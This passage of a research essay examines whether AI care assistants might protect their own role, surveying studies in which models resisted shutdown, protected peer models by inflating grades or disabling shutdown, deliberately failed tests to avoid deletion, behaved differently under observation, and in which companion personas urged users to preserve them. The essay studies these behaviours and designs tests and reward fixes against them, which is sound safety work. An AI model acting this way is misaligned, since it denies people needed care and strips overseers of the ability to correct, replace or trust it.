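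Some of their results count against access protection as an explanation. In one run of another scenario, GPT-5.5 found evidence that the founder it worked for was misleading his investors, and it warned the investors after he had told it to stop taking actions. An agent trying to keep its user's trust would be unlikely to do that.

### Protecting a colleague

In most of Anthropic's runs, the models had an assigned goal that the harm would serve. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues gave their agent no such goal. The agent had to grade another model's work or manage the server files that contained that model, and doing this faithfully would lead to the other model's shutdown. Nobody asked the agent to protect the other model, and all it was told about that model was how the two had worked together in the past.

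The first version of the study covered seven models, and a later one added an eighth. In some runs, every model protected its colleague, another AI model, by inflating the colleague's grade, disabling its shutdown or moving its files. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a colleague with a good record in 99.7 per cent of runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended instead to refuse the task openly, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that its colleague deserved an appeal. All seven original models gave some protection even to colleagues that had been uncooperative.

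Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 1 per cent of runs when it worked alone and in 31 per cent when it had a colleague. Gemini 3 Flash's stated reason was that its colleague would "lose its partner". A care-giving assistant could resist withdrawal on the same grounds, because the person it helps would lose it. Concern for someone else would then lead a model to protect itself when it otherwise almost never did. This explanation is a guess, because the quoted reason and the 31 per cent figure come from different models, and a model's stated reasons can be wrong. Song told Kahn that her team doesn't know why the models behave this way.

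*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication, reran the scenarios on five of the models. In most scenarios, the models again gave more protection to colleagues with better records. The size of the effect was less stable. Gemini 3 Flash's rates differed from the published ones by more than 20 percentage points, and the original team also got different results when it reran that model.

The replication then replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade. The four models tested protected the human about as much as the AI, so loyalty among machines is an unlikely explanation. Reluctance to harm a good colleague fits the results better, and models could have learned it from human writing. That reluctance would make an assistant protective of the man, but under the clinic's plan the assistant loses its place, not him. No run tested whether a model protects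 its own role in a relationship when the other party would be better off without it.

The replication also followed one small open model, OLMo-3-7B, through three stages of training. The combined rate of the four kinds of protective behaviour changed little (16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 per cent), but the mix of behaviours shifted. Moving the colleague's files fell from 9.1 to 2.8 per cent, while behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7 to 5.0 per cent. One small model is weak evidence, but if care-giving agents are similar, a developer who trains away one form of clinging, such as tearful goodbyes, should check whether another has become more common.

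### How much depends on the wording

A model given unclear instructions can appear to want to survive. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave 13 models a series of maths problems, then told them that asking for the next problem would switch them off. The three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided the shutdown and went on answering in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the instruction put shutdown above everything else, Grok 4's rate also fell to 2 per cent.

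Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) reports a similar test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each wording. It used a strict measure, under which even a brief look around before complying counted as a failure:

| What the researchers told the model | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| To solve the problems, with no advance word about a shutdown | 7% |
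| That a shutdown notice might come and it must comply | 84% |
| That complying took priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it after a wipe | 100% |
| To solve the problems, with the shutdown only after it had finished | 100% |

When the model did not comply despite the advance warning, its reasoning was about finishing the problems or saving its answers, and often also about whether the notice was part of the puzzle. The clearer wording worked just as well on o3 and o4-mini. Google DeepMind concludes that this test gives little evidence of a survival drive, though it does not rule out a mild preference.

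In March 2026 Google DeepMind published broader counter-evidence. According to Kahn, it showed that blackmail and other covert self-preservation in earlier tests came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the goal. Without such language the risk fell to almost nothing, and companies almost never include such language in their real prompts. This is a strong reason to discount the headline rates for threatened agents. It applies less to the peer experiments, because Song says her team's prompts contained no such language. It also does not easily explain the Anthropic runs in which Alex had no assigned goal.

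Unlike most businesses, a care company may naturally write "Nothing matters more than this patient's recovery" in a prompt for a wellbeing assistant, which is the kind of language Google DeepMind removed. Training on long-term welfare could have a similar effect without any such language, because it rewards the model for pursuing one outcome over months. No one has tested either possibility, so the March result is not yet a reason to be reassured about care-giving agents.

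### Rare shortcuts in ordinary work

In *Instrumental Choices* (2026), Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko tested how often agents protect themselves or grab resources in realistic, low-stakes settings. They gave ten models seven computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that broke the rules. In one task, the agent had to submit an analysis before its machine was due to be retired under a technician's schedule, which it could tamper with. In another, it answered support tickets and could leave hidden notes for its own later sessions. Each model did eight versions of every task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

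The agents took a shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. The rate depended much more on what the agent could do than on how dramatic the task sounded:

| Change to the task | Effect on the shortcut rate |
|---|---|
| The official procedure no longer works | Up 15.7 points |
| The rules allow the shortcut | Up 6.2 points |
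| The rules are vague | Up 4.8 points |
| The rules allow the shortcut, but it no longer helps | 7.6 points lower than when it helps |
| The task is critical, or the prompt speaks of existential stakes | No comparable rise |

The fourth row is the best evidence in these studies that some of the behaviour is instrumental. With permission held constant, agents used the shortcut less when it was useless. But the researchers saw no coherent strategy against the users. The agents typically tried the official procedure, got stuck and then used whatever worked. Three tasks produced 73 of the 86 cases, and these included the task with the retiring machine but not the one with the hidden notes. The agents seem to have been more willing to cheat to finish a current task than to prepare for their own future, although the tasks also differ in other ways.

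Giving the models an acceptable way to fail also made them take the shortcut less often. In a follow-up on the three worst tasks, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official procedure didn't work. That fell to 4 of 18 when they could report that they were stuck and have the report count as completing the task. A reminder of the policy had the same effect, as did an explicit ban in the prompt. An assistant judged only on whether the man gets well has no acceptable way to fail. It would have less reason to hold on to its access to him if it could close the case by reporting that he needs more than it can give.

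All seven tasks were short, and none involved a live person or a memory that lasted for months. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues therefore urge caution in applying their results elsewhere. A 5 per cent rate in office work could overstate or understate the rate in care.

### A task to finish or a wish to continue

An agent can resist shutdown because it has a task to finish, or because it wants to go on existing whatever its task. The two motives lead to the same behaviour until someone changes the situation:

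| Change | If it protects itself to finish a task | If it has a general wish to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Its user puts shutdown above the task | Complies | May resist, unless obedience matters more to it |
| It has already finished the task | Complies | Resists |
| A successor will do the task equally well | Complies | Resists |

The models in Google DeepMind's test complied in the first two situations, which is consistent with self-protection that only serves the current task. Critics can reply that the instrumental argument requires nothing more. An agent will resist shutdown in most tasks if it works out each time that it can't finish once it is off, even if it has no lasting wish to survive. That is true, but a developer can deal with this kind of resistance by writing a better task, which would do little against a general wish to continue.

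The two motives are harder to separate in a care-giving assistant. Unlike the maths problems, looking after the man has no end point, so nobody can wait for the task to finish before switching the assistant off. If its goal is to improve his life, it could protect itself for as long as he lives without wanting to survive for its own sake. The third row of the table then matters most, because an equally good successor could meet the goal of keeping him well, but not the goal of keeping him well under the original assistant's care.

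A goal that a model acquired over months of training may be harder to override than one given in a prompt. Gemini's prompt told it to solve maths problems, and another sentence in the same prompt was enough to override that goal. Claude Haiku 4.5's refusals could be an example of a trained goal persisting, if its safety training had taught it a notion of harm broad enough to cover shutting down a colleague. Kahn reports that Potter and colleagues list this as one of several possible explanations.

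### Companions that ask their users to save them

Outside the laboratory, the nearest cases come from people in relationships with chatbots. In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people with companions on general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, analysed survey answers from 43, and collected about 41,900 posts and comments from a Reddit forum on the subject. In August 2025, OpenAI gave little notice before replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5, and many users felt that their companion had changed or gone.

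Some users moved their companion to another company's model by copying over its instructions and their saved history. Many interviewees said their companion had encouraged the move. One companion expressed panic and another said it was afraid of disappearing. Others wrote "memory documents", which are records of the relationship, or asked their users to keep them. Lee and colleagues think such appeals probably helped motivate the users. One woman's companion said the same things on Grok as it had on ChatGPT, "maybe a little less poetic".

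Imitation fits this behaviour better than planning or a habit learned from retention data. Although the AI appears to be protecting its access by getting the person to move it to safety, a move to Grok ends the ChatGPT model's contact with the user, so it cannot protect any reward that model might expect. A company that trained for return visits would also penalise advice to switch to a competitor. The move preserves only a character, and a model imitating a love story would have that character plead for its life.

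The evidence is what users remember and how they understood it. They may have told the companion about the coming update and asked what to do, which would make a frightened answer more likely. Lee and colleagues recruited mostly from communities of people attached to their companions, so their sample can't show how common such appeals are. A clinic should still take the cases seriously. If the assistant's character asked the man on Thursday night to copy it into a commercial chatbot, the clinic would complete its handoff on Friday, but he might keep talking to much the same companion with nobody supervising it.

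*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Adele Lopez, September 2025) describes users who believed they had awakened a conscious being in a chatbot, usually GPT-4o. Lopez looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts and concluded that the personas drew these users into working on the personas' behalf. The users archived text from which the persona could be restored, posted prompts that would produce similar personas, campaigned for AI rights and set the persona up with other providers. Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a surge from about the start of April. She calls most of the cases parasitic, mainly because the personas reinforced false beliefs, but describes many others as fairly harmless. She also says that something can be a parasite without having intentions.

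Her sample is much better evidence that the pattern exists than it is for her account of who is at risk. She searched for cases among people who post in public, so she has no rate for ordinary users and no comparison group. Without a comparison group, her impression that heavy cannabis use or an interest in mysticism predicts these cases is only a hypothesis. She also found few full transcripts, and in those the user had often begun with a prompt that someone else wrote to bring out such a persona, so the user had asked for at least part of what followed.

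Lopez's reading is also open to dispute. She treats the persona as the agent and the language model as the material it runs on. *Persona Parasitology* argues that what spreads is a pattern of text, and that the persona is closer to a symptom. Researchers find the text that people were moved to save and repost, because the rest disappears with the chat. This can happen without any persona wanting anything, just as repeated choices between versions can produce a clingy chatbot without any engineer wanting one.

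The same essay suggests that the count misses quiet, harmless cases because nobody hears about them. It predicts that personas in long private relationships will do less harm than those that recruit people to post, since such relationships depend on a user who can still cope. That is mildly encouraging for care-giving agents, but the essay also predicts that some personas will win as much devotion as possible while leaving their users just functional enough to continue.

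### What a test of helpers would have to add

None of these studies includes a model trained on a person's welfare, and the experiments on replacement include no person who stands to gain or lose from it. An experiment on helpers could train two versions of the assistant that differ only in their records. For one, the reward would follow patients after a handoff, and for the other it would stop. The researchers would then announce a successor who adds 1.2 units a week to the man's life, compared with the assistant's 1:

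| What drives the assistant | Reward followed patients after handoffs | Reward stopped at handoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Access as a means to reward | Hands over | Resists |
| A general wish to continue | Resists | Resists |
| Obedience to the clinic | Hands over | Hands over |

A difference between the two versions would be the first direct evidence for the instrumental claim in a care-giving assistant. The assistant would also have to know how good its successor is, because an assistant that underrates its successor will resist replacement in both versions.

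The experiment would also need a worse successor, one who adds only 0.8. A good assistant should object to that replacement, so the researchers would have to give it an honest way to object and count only what goes beyond that as resistance. Testing only for blackmail would be too crude, because a helper has easier ways to resist, such as delaying the introduction, giving the successor faint praise or reminding the man how long it took him to open up. The researchers could make the same announcement after one conversation and after three months of conversations to see whether a shared history makes such conduct more likely, as it did in the peer experiments.

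## Testing whether a helper protects its own access

An experiment could vary whether calling for help ends the assistant's role, while keeping the man's condition and prospects the same. Few existing tests do this. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies of self-preservation, including Anthropic's blackmail tests, and finds that they cannot yet distinguish resistance that serves a goal from simpler patterns triggered by the scenario.

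### Four versions of one evening

Every version of the test uses the same conversation, word for word, until the man lets slip one evening that he no longer takes his tablets. The assistant then decides whether to message the clinic. An early message is worth 2 units to him and brings in a therapist who takes charge of his care. In half of the versions the assistant keeps its evening talks with him afterwards, and in the other half the clinic withdraws the assistant.

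Withdrawing the assistant would normally change his care too, so the researchers have to keep the total help he gets the same whether or not the evening talks continue. That help is worth 1.2 units a week after a message in the better-care versions, 0.8 after a message in the worse-care ones, and 1 if the assistant stays silent. At γ = 0.95, a message is then worth 2 + 0.2 × 19 = 5.8 units to him if the new care is better, and 2 − 0.2 × 19 = −1.8 if it is worse.

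| What drives the assistant | Better care, assistant stays | Better care, clinic withdraws it | Worse care, assistant stays | Worse care, clinic withdraws it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man's welfare | Messages | Messages | Silent | Silent |
| Planning to keep access | Messages | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Habit of keeping people talking | Mostly silent | Mostly silent | Mostly silent | Mostly silent |
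| Imitating a devoted companion | Messages | Mostly silent | Messages | Mostly silent |
| Instruction to keep problems in the app | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |

The planner in the table stops receiving reward when contact ends. Withdrawal reduces its reward by 19 units, far more than the message is worth. Its role changes its choice only when the new care is better, because it would keep quiet about worse care whatever its role. A devoted companion in a story reacts to the parting itself, so a helper that imitates one should show a difference between roles whether the new care is better or worse.

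A habit or blanket instruction that lowers escalation equally in every version produces no gap, so researchers also need to compare the overall escalation rate with what is right for the man. Other habits and instructions would produce a gap. For example, a company might tell the assistant never to lose a patient, or the word "transfer" might have preceded low scores in training. All four versions should therefore use the same wording as far as possible.

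Without the worse-care versions, an assistant that steps aside for anyone would look perfect. This problem arose in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026), which presented 23 language models with 1,000 invented software upgrades, each twice. The model played the system in use one time and its proposed successor the other. The benchmark scores were the same both times and favoured the successor on average. The researchers counted how often a model defended the old system when playing it but recommended the upgrade when playing the successor. The rate was above 40 per cent for most models but 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a further test with real benchmark results, however, Sonnet 4.5 often agreed to make way for models with lower scores, so its consistency may have been only deference.

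The bias was largest when the successor was less than 2 percentage points better, which let the models argue that the gain didn't justify switching. A test of helpers should therefore include a therapist who is only slightly better than the helper. Migliarini and colleagues also asked the models to judge the same upgrades from an outsider's position. Researchers could likewise ask the model, as an adviser with no role in the case, whether someone else's assistant should message the clinic. If its advice doesn't depend on whether that assistant stays, but its own behaviour depends on whether it stays itself, honest doubts about the man's care are unlikely to explain the difference.

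### A gap of twelve points

Suppose researchers run the two better-care versions 400 times each. The results in this example are invented. The assistant messages the clinic in 320 cases (80 per cent) when it would stay on, and in 272 (68 per cent) when the clinic would withdraw it. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance if they repeated the experiment, is

√(0.80 × 0.20/400 + 0.68 × 0.32/400) ≈ 0.031

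The gap is 12 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of about 6 to 18. For every 100 people relapsing, about 12 more would go without a call to the clinic because of a fact that doesn't affect their welfare.

That interval is correct only if the 800 cases are unrelated. If each version were tested on its own 20 invented patients, 20 times each, answers about the same patient would resemble one another. A correlation of 0.1 between those answers would widen the interval to about 2 to 22 points, and a correlation of 0.2 would widen it to −1 to 25 points. Using the same patients in both versions would recover much of the lost precision.

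A 12-point gap would be reason enough for a clinic to change the product. It would not show that the assistant had a plan, because a clingy character or an instruction never to lose a patient could produce the same gap.

### Signs of a plan

Varying how much time the assistant has left in its role can help to separate these causes. At γ = 0.95, a planner loses 1.85 units if it misses the last two weeks of a programme, 2.7 if it misses three weeks, 8.7 for twelve weeks and 17.7 for a full year. A strict planner would therefore send a message worth 2 units with two weeks left and withhold it with three. A noisier planner would become less willing to send it as the remaining time grew, with most of the change in the first few months. If the cause is a habit of keeping people talking, the assistant should be as willing to send the message with a year left as with a week left.

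An assistant that imitates human attachment might also respond to time, since a parting is sadder after a year together than after a week. Its response would depend on the time it has already spent with the man, whereas an assistant that plans to keep its access would respond only to the time remaining. The researchers should therefore vary past and remaining time separately, for example by giving the assistant a long history with the man and only one week left.

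The gap should also persist when the researchers remove the company's instructions and then the character. The same check could trace the source of the companion apps' farewells. Adding an instruction to give way is less informative, because it can suppress the behaviour whatever the cause. When Migliarini and colleagues told one Qwen model to accept replacement, its rate of inconsistent choices fell from 76.6 to 32.1 per cent, but the drop doesn't explain what caused the original rate.

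Researchers with access to training can also compare checkpoints, the copies of a model saved at different stages. They could train two copies of the same model, rewarding both for the man's weekly welfare until contact ends, with γ = 0.5 for one and γ = 0.95 for the other. Losing access would reduce future reward by 1 unit for the short-horizon copy and 19 for the long-horizon copy, while the message would add 2 units for both. If the gap appeared only in the long-horizon copy and grew during training, the reward would be its likely cause.

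Both copies would need the same training text, because text alone can teach a model to argue for its own continued operation. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on answers that treat the model's continued operation as worth preserving, including answers to the question "Are you alive?" The models also argued for themselves in new situations. One played a university help-desk assistant during an account migration, and the user repeatedly asked it for a short incident note. It recommended keeping itself available, citing the troubleshooting context it had built up. The effect was strongest when the training answers gave the model a personal stake in continuing.

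A clean difference between checkpoints could come from either habit or planning, since long-horizon training can produce both. If the long-horizon copy also changed its choice when the researchers told it that only a week remained, it would be taking the future loss into account. Together, the two results would be good evidence of planning.

### A pharmacy agent that has to report itself

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest published test. In one scenario, a hospital pharmacy agent finds that its own dose checks are faulty and must file a safety report that will get it deactivated. A simulated employee raises the problem, leaves the decision to the agent and then says nothing more. This agent has no relationship with a patient, but its choice is much like the assistant's, because protecting people means giving up its role.

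Zhang and colleagues wrote 12 scenarios with this structure and ran them on 15 models. In the standard versions, the agent resisted and the necessary step never happened in 24 per cent of runs. They then changed one feature at a time:

| Change to the scenario | Effect on blocked outcomes |
|---|---|
| The agent faces restriction instead of permanent deletion | Down 12 points |
| The work will get done without the agent | Down 8 points |
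| The step happens by default unless the agent stops it | Down 8 points |
| A better successor is ready | Down 5 points, which could be chance |

Deletion therefore accounted for about half of the blocked outcomes, although the researchers had to rewrite several sentences to remove it, so other changes in wording may have contributed to the effect. The share of runs in which the agent cited its own fate fell from 10 to 3 per cent, while the share in which it cited its task stayed at 12 per cent. An agent that resisted only for the hospital's sake should have stopped when a better successor was ready. The estimate is too imprecise to tell whether having a successor ready made a difference, since the 95 per cent interval runs from no effect to a drop of 9 percentage points.

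Results also varied widely between models. Replacing deletion with restriction cut blocked outcomes by 39 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, but none of the changes had much effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Further comparisons kept the decision the same but changed who would be harmed by it. Agents deliberately failed a knowledge test in 24 per cent of runs when a high score would lead to their deletion, and in 5 per cent when the score changed nothing. But when told to uninstall themselves and delete their memory, agents resisted in 54 per cent of runs if that memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes, compared with 10 per cent if it didn't. In a cost-cutting task, they protected an ordinary software tool at least as often as themselves (64 against 51 per cent).

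The result with the tool suggests a useful control for helpers. In an extra version of the test, messaging the clinic would end the man's place in a sleep class, but the assistant would stay. If the assistant were just as reluctant to message the clinic in that version, it would be protecting existing arrangements in general rather than its own access.

This is the best evidence so far that an agent's own fate can affect whether it does what safety requires. It doesn't establish the claim about helpers, because Zhang and colleagues didn't train the models on anyone's welfare, the runs lasted at most 20 turns, and permanent deletion is a much greater loss than the end of one role.

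### Models that suspect a test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one of its pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 per cent of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

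A model can consider whether it is being tested without changing what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) draws on Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, in which internal signs linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. Anthropic did not report whether test awareness made those choices better or worse.

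Telling a model that it is in a test has had very different effects. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task to tell the model that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7 per cent of runs, down from 34, while Fable 5.1 cheated in 53 per cent, down from 57. peralice calls these results tentative because they come from a couple of days' work. In SurvAIval, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B described nearly every run as a probable test in their reasoning, yet Kimi K3 resisted in 29 per cent of them and Qwen3.8-27B in 48 per cent.

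In the crossed experiment, an assistant's suspicion that it is being tested would mostly hide a gap. Suppose the assistant suspects a test 90 per cent of the time and shows the invented 12-point gap only when it takes the case as real. The measured gap would shrink to 1.2 points, and the researchers would need nearly 18,000 cases per version, instead of about 200, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Finding no gap would therefore be weak evidence that such an assistant shows none in cases it takes as real.

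The assistant could also behave differently between versions if one looked more like a test. An AI that must choose between its job and a patient is a familiar plot, and an assistant that recognised it might behave unusually well in the version where its access is at stake. The researchers could make this less likely by stating the withdrawal of access in a routine line of the clinic's settings, and they should compare how often the assistant mentions a test in each version.

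If the assistant stays silent while suspecting a test, its silence is still evidence. AISI investigated an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people outside its task, often reasoning that they were simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

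### Searching for harmful conversations

It would be unethical to leave people in a relapse to see whether an assistant calls for help, so most tests will use simulated patients. Chandra, Navneet and Zhang (2026) show in *TherapyProbe* how such patients can uncover failures that single questions miss. They tested three open mental health chatbots, which had given suitable crisis resources in 85 to 92 per cent of cases when a user spoke of suicide directly.

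A small language model played patients who differed in diagnosis, attachment style and attitude to therapy. Each patient had scores for distress, trust and readiness to disclose. A dismissive reply raised distress and lowered trust, while an empathic one did the opposite. At every turn the patient chose one of six moves, such as testing a boundary, asking for validation or revealing a crisis.

The program chose these moves by *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method that tries many continuations and spends more effort on the promising ones while still trying the others. Here, the promising continuations were those likely to end in harm. A second language model looked for failures in the conversation, and the search's reward was highest for a missed crisis (1.0) and lowest for fading empathy or a loss of trust (0.4).

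With six patients per chatbot, the search found 67 distinct routes to failure, while choosing moves at random found 29 with the same amount of computing. The most common failure, reached by 19 routes, was a "validation spiral", in which the chatbot keeps affirming hopeless thoughts without offering another view or a way to cope. Each reply sounds kind, but within 12 to 15 turns the patient is more hopeless than at the start. Another 15 routes led to a missed crisis, and 9 led to "boundary erosion", the category closest to fostering dependence. Three practitioners reviewed 12 of the transcripts and, for 10 of them, agreed on whether there was cause for concern.

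On labelled examples, 68 per cent of the failure detector's boundary-erosion flags were right, and it found 65 per cent of the real cases. If its accuracy in each category were the same in the search, about 18 of the 67 routes would be false alarms. The true number could be higher, because the search looks for whatever the detector flags, including its errors.

None of these chatbots risked losing a role, and a search for failures cannot show how common they are. But researchers could use TherapyProbe to find conversations in which a chatbot misses indirect signs of a crisis, cut each one off just before the decision, and use the same transcript in all four versions of the experiment. Otherwise, the patient would react to the assistant, and the versions would soon differ in more than the assistant's role.

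Simulated people also behave as their designers tell them to. Chandra and colleagues designed their simulated patients to gain trust when shown empathy. Singh and colleagues told their simulated users to keep escalating even after the chatbot voiced concern, and Zhang and colleagues' simulated employee never objects to a delay. The result of an access test depends on how likely the man is to leave after a message to the clinic, and in a simulation the designer sets that likelihood.

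### Judges that disagree

Researchers can use the log to check whether a message went to the clinic, without needing a judge. They shouldn't rely on the conversation, because in 35 per cent of the SurvAIval runs with resistance, the agent promised to take the step but never did. In another 13 per cent, it used the right tool but altered what it submitted, for instance by omitting important information from a report. An assistant could tell the clinic that the man is "sleeping a little less" and not mention the tablets, so someone also has to read the messages.

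AI judges can do much of that reading, but they are unreliable on the subtle behaviour that matters here. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) used four AI judges to read the same 200 replies to users with suicidal thoughts. Their estimates of the share of replies that advised keeping dangerous means out of reach ranged from 21 to 25 per cent, but their estimates of the share in which the chatbot presented itself as a source of support ranged from 14.5 to 35 per cent. Some of the spread may come from missing data, because one judge returned unreadable answers for 36 replies and another for 69.

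If a judge makes errors at the same rate in every version, the measured gap will be smaller than the true one. For example, a judge that accepts 70 per cent of proper messages to the clinic and 10 per cent of inadequate ones would reduce a true gap of 12 points to about 7. A judge that is told the clinic is about to withdraw the assistant could also create a gap by labelling an innocent sentence as clinging, so the researchers should hide that fact from it. Careful preparation seems to help. Zhang and colleagues tuned their judge on human labels, and their two judges agreed on whether the agent had resisted in 96 per cent of runs.

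### Effects that take months

A test that looks at a single decision about a relapse may miss an assistant's tendency to protect its access. Suppose one version of an assistant would keep its role and suggests outside help in 10 per cent of weeks, while another would lose its role and suggests it in 8 per cent. The average wait for the first suggestion grows from 10 weeks to 12.5. No single conversation would look wrong, and researchers looking at one week would need about 3,200 cases per version to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

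Few studies run long enough to detect this. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave 19 people an emotional support companion and recorded 1,093 sessions over only 14 days. They cite a review of 32 randomised trials of AI emotional support that found short-term benefits for depression and anxiety but no significant long-term benefits. Most of those trials followed participants for eight weeks or less.

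*Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports a follow-up survey of Character.AI users that links sustained use for companionship to less contact with people and, through that, to lower wellbeing. By the follow-up, 108 respondents had stopped using the app, and people who had used it more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using it. A survey can't show whether the app lowered users' wellbeing or unhappy people kept returning to it. Inferring a policy from months of transcripts, as Chu and colleagues did, could reveal a drift in the assistant's replies but wouldn't show what caused it either.

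A clinic that had not yet decided whether patients should keep the app after a referral could run a better test. It could randomly assign each patient to keep or lose the app after a referral, tell the assistant which rule applies, and count referrals over six months. Every patient would get the same therapist, and a nurse who independently reviewed the sleep records could step in whenever the assistant made no referral. The trial would involve real patients and real stakes, so the assistant would also have less reason to suspect a test.

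## Changing what the helper is rewarded for

If tests show that the assistant messages the clinic less often when doing so would make it lose its role, the developer can change the reward. In the weekly model, a good reward has to lead the assistant to the right choice in three cases. It should hand the man over to a therapist who adds 1.2 units a week. It should send the warning if his sister and a nurse would take over after he left. It should keep quiet if nobody would, since he would then gain 2 units from the warning but lose 2.85. Most of the remedies researchers have proposed lead to the right choice in one or two of these cases and the wrong choice in another.

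### Counting his welfare after the handoff

The most direct remedy is to keep counting the man's welfare when someone else looks after him. The handoff is then worth 24, staying is worth 20, and the assistant gets all three decisions right if its estimates are right. The hard part is collecting the data.

Suppose the clinic follows him for six months after a handoff and counts nothing later. The handoff is then worth 24 × (1 − 0.95²⁶), or about 17.7, so the assistant keeps him. The clinic would have to follow him for 35 weeks before the handoff was worth more than keeping him. An easier fix is to stop counting on the same date whether he stays or goes, which makes staying worth 14.7 and the handoff 17.7. Scoring missing answers as zero also undervalues the handoff. If three in ten people never reply after a handoff, it is worth 16.8 on average.

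The clinic also has to find out what effect the handoff had. Suppose people's average scores over six months vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points a week, the clinic needs about 880 people in each group. It has to assign them at random, because people in more trouble are more likely to get a referral. A small provider will not have that many people. It could pool its data with other providers, or rely on published trials of human therapists, though the patients in those trials may differ from its own.

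### Paying the assistant to leave

A clinic without such data could pay the assistant 20 units whenever its role ends, which is what it expects from staying. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed this idea for a more dramatic case, in which someone sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turns against people. The AI has a reason to seize the detonator first. Armstrong removes that reason by changing what the explosion is worth to it:

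new value = old value − average value if the event happens + average value if it does not

For the therapist, this gives 24 − 24 + 20 = 20. For a telephone helpline that adds 0.3 units a week, it gives 6 − 6 + 20 = 20. The assistant no longer has a reason to keep the man from the therapist, but when it plans a referral, it also has no reason to prefer the therapist to the helpline.

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or switch it off. They prove that if an agent's reward for shutdown is too low, it will give up some reward to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed, and if the reward for shutdown is too high, it will give up some reward to get the button pressed. A flat reward of 20 is therefore right only for a patient whose care is worth 20 to the assistant. If the assistant could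 add 1.5 units a week to someone's life, staying would be worth 30, and the assistant would try to stay.

Armstrong's correction avoids this by adjusting the compensating reward to each case, but Soares and colleagues found that until someone presses the button, the corrected agent behaves exactly as if nobody ever will. Suppose the assistant could keep case notes for a successor. The notes take up a little of each talk, which leaves the man 0.1 units worse off in all, but they would make him 5 units better off if a handoff came. The assistant wouldn't keep them even if that benefit were 500 units, because the correction cancels any gain or loss in its reward from what happens after the handoff. Once a handoff has begun, the correction is a constant, so the assistant again tries to do the handoff well, but it has no notes to pass on.

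The correction has the same problem when the assistant decides whether to send the warning. If the man deletes the app, the correction makes up the whole loss, so the assistant compares a gain of 2 with a loss of 0 and sends the warning. Sending it is right if his sister would step in, but wrong if nobody would.

When the payment is calculated also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a version in which the payment equals what the agent would expect to earn once it has reached the state where a person can press the button. The agent may then avoid that state. Suppose the clinic reviews each case before a handoff, and the review lowers the man's trust so much that the assistant's further help is worth only 12. If the clinic calculates the payment after the review, the assistant is 8 units better off avoiding the review.

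### A short horizon and a nurse's judgement

Shortening the horizon makes warning the person clearly the better choice for the assistant, because at γ = 0.5 a 15 per cent risk of losing access lowers its expected reward by only 0.15 units. But the assistant still refuses to refer the person to the therapist if its reward stops at the handoff, since staying is worth 2 and leaving is worth 0. It also rejects improvements that come slowly. For example, a sleep programme that makes this week worse by 0.5 and every later week better by 0.1 is worth 1.4 units overall at γ = 0.95, but loses 0.4 at γ = 0.5.

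Experiments on agents that gather information show a similar drawback. In *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), agents that learned from the final outcome behaved most like an ideal long-term planner. Agents that learned from a one-step reward for each action behaved most like a planner that values information only for the next step.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, keep the short horizon but get the foresight from somewhere else. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent picks the action *a* in situation *s* that maximises

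r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where r is the immediate reward and A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Training never passes later rewards back to earlier actions. Oralytics, the toothbrushing app, already does something like this with its hand-written penalty for too many messages.

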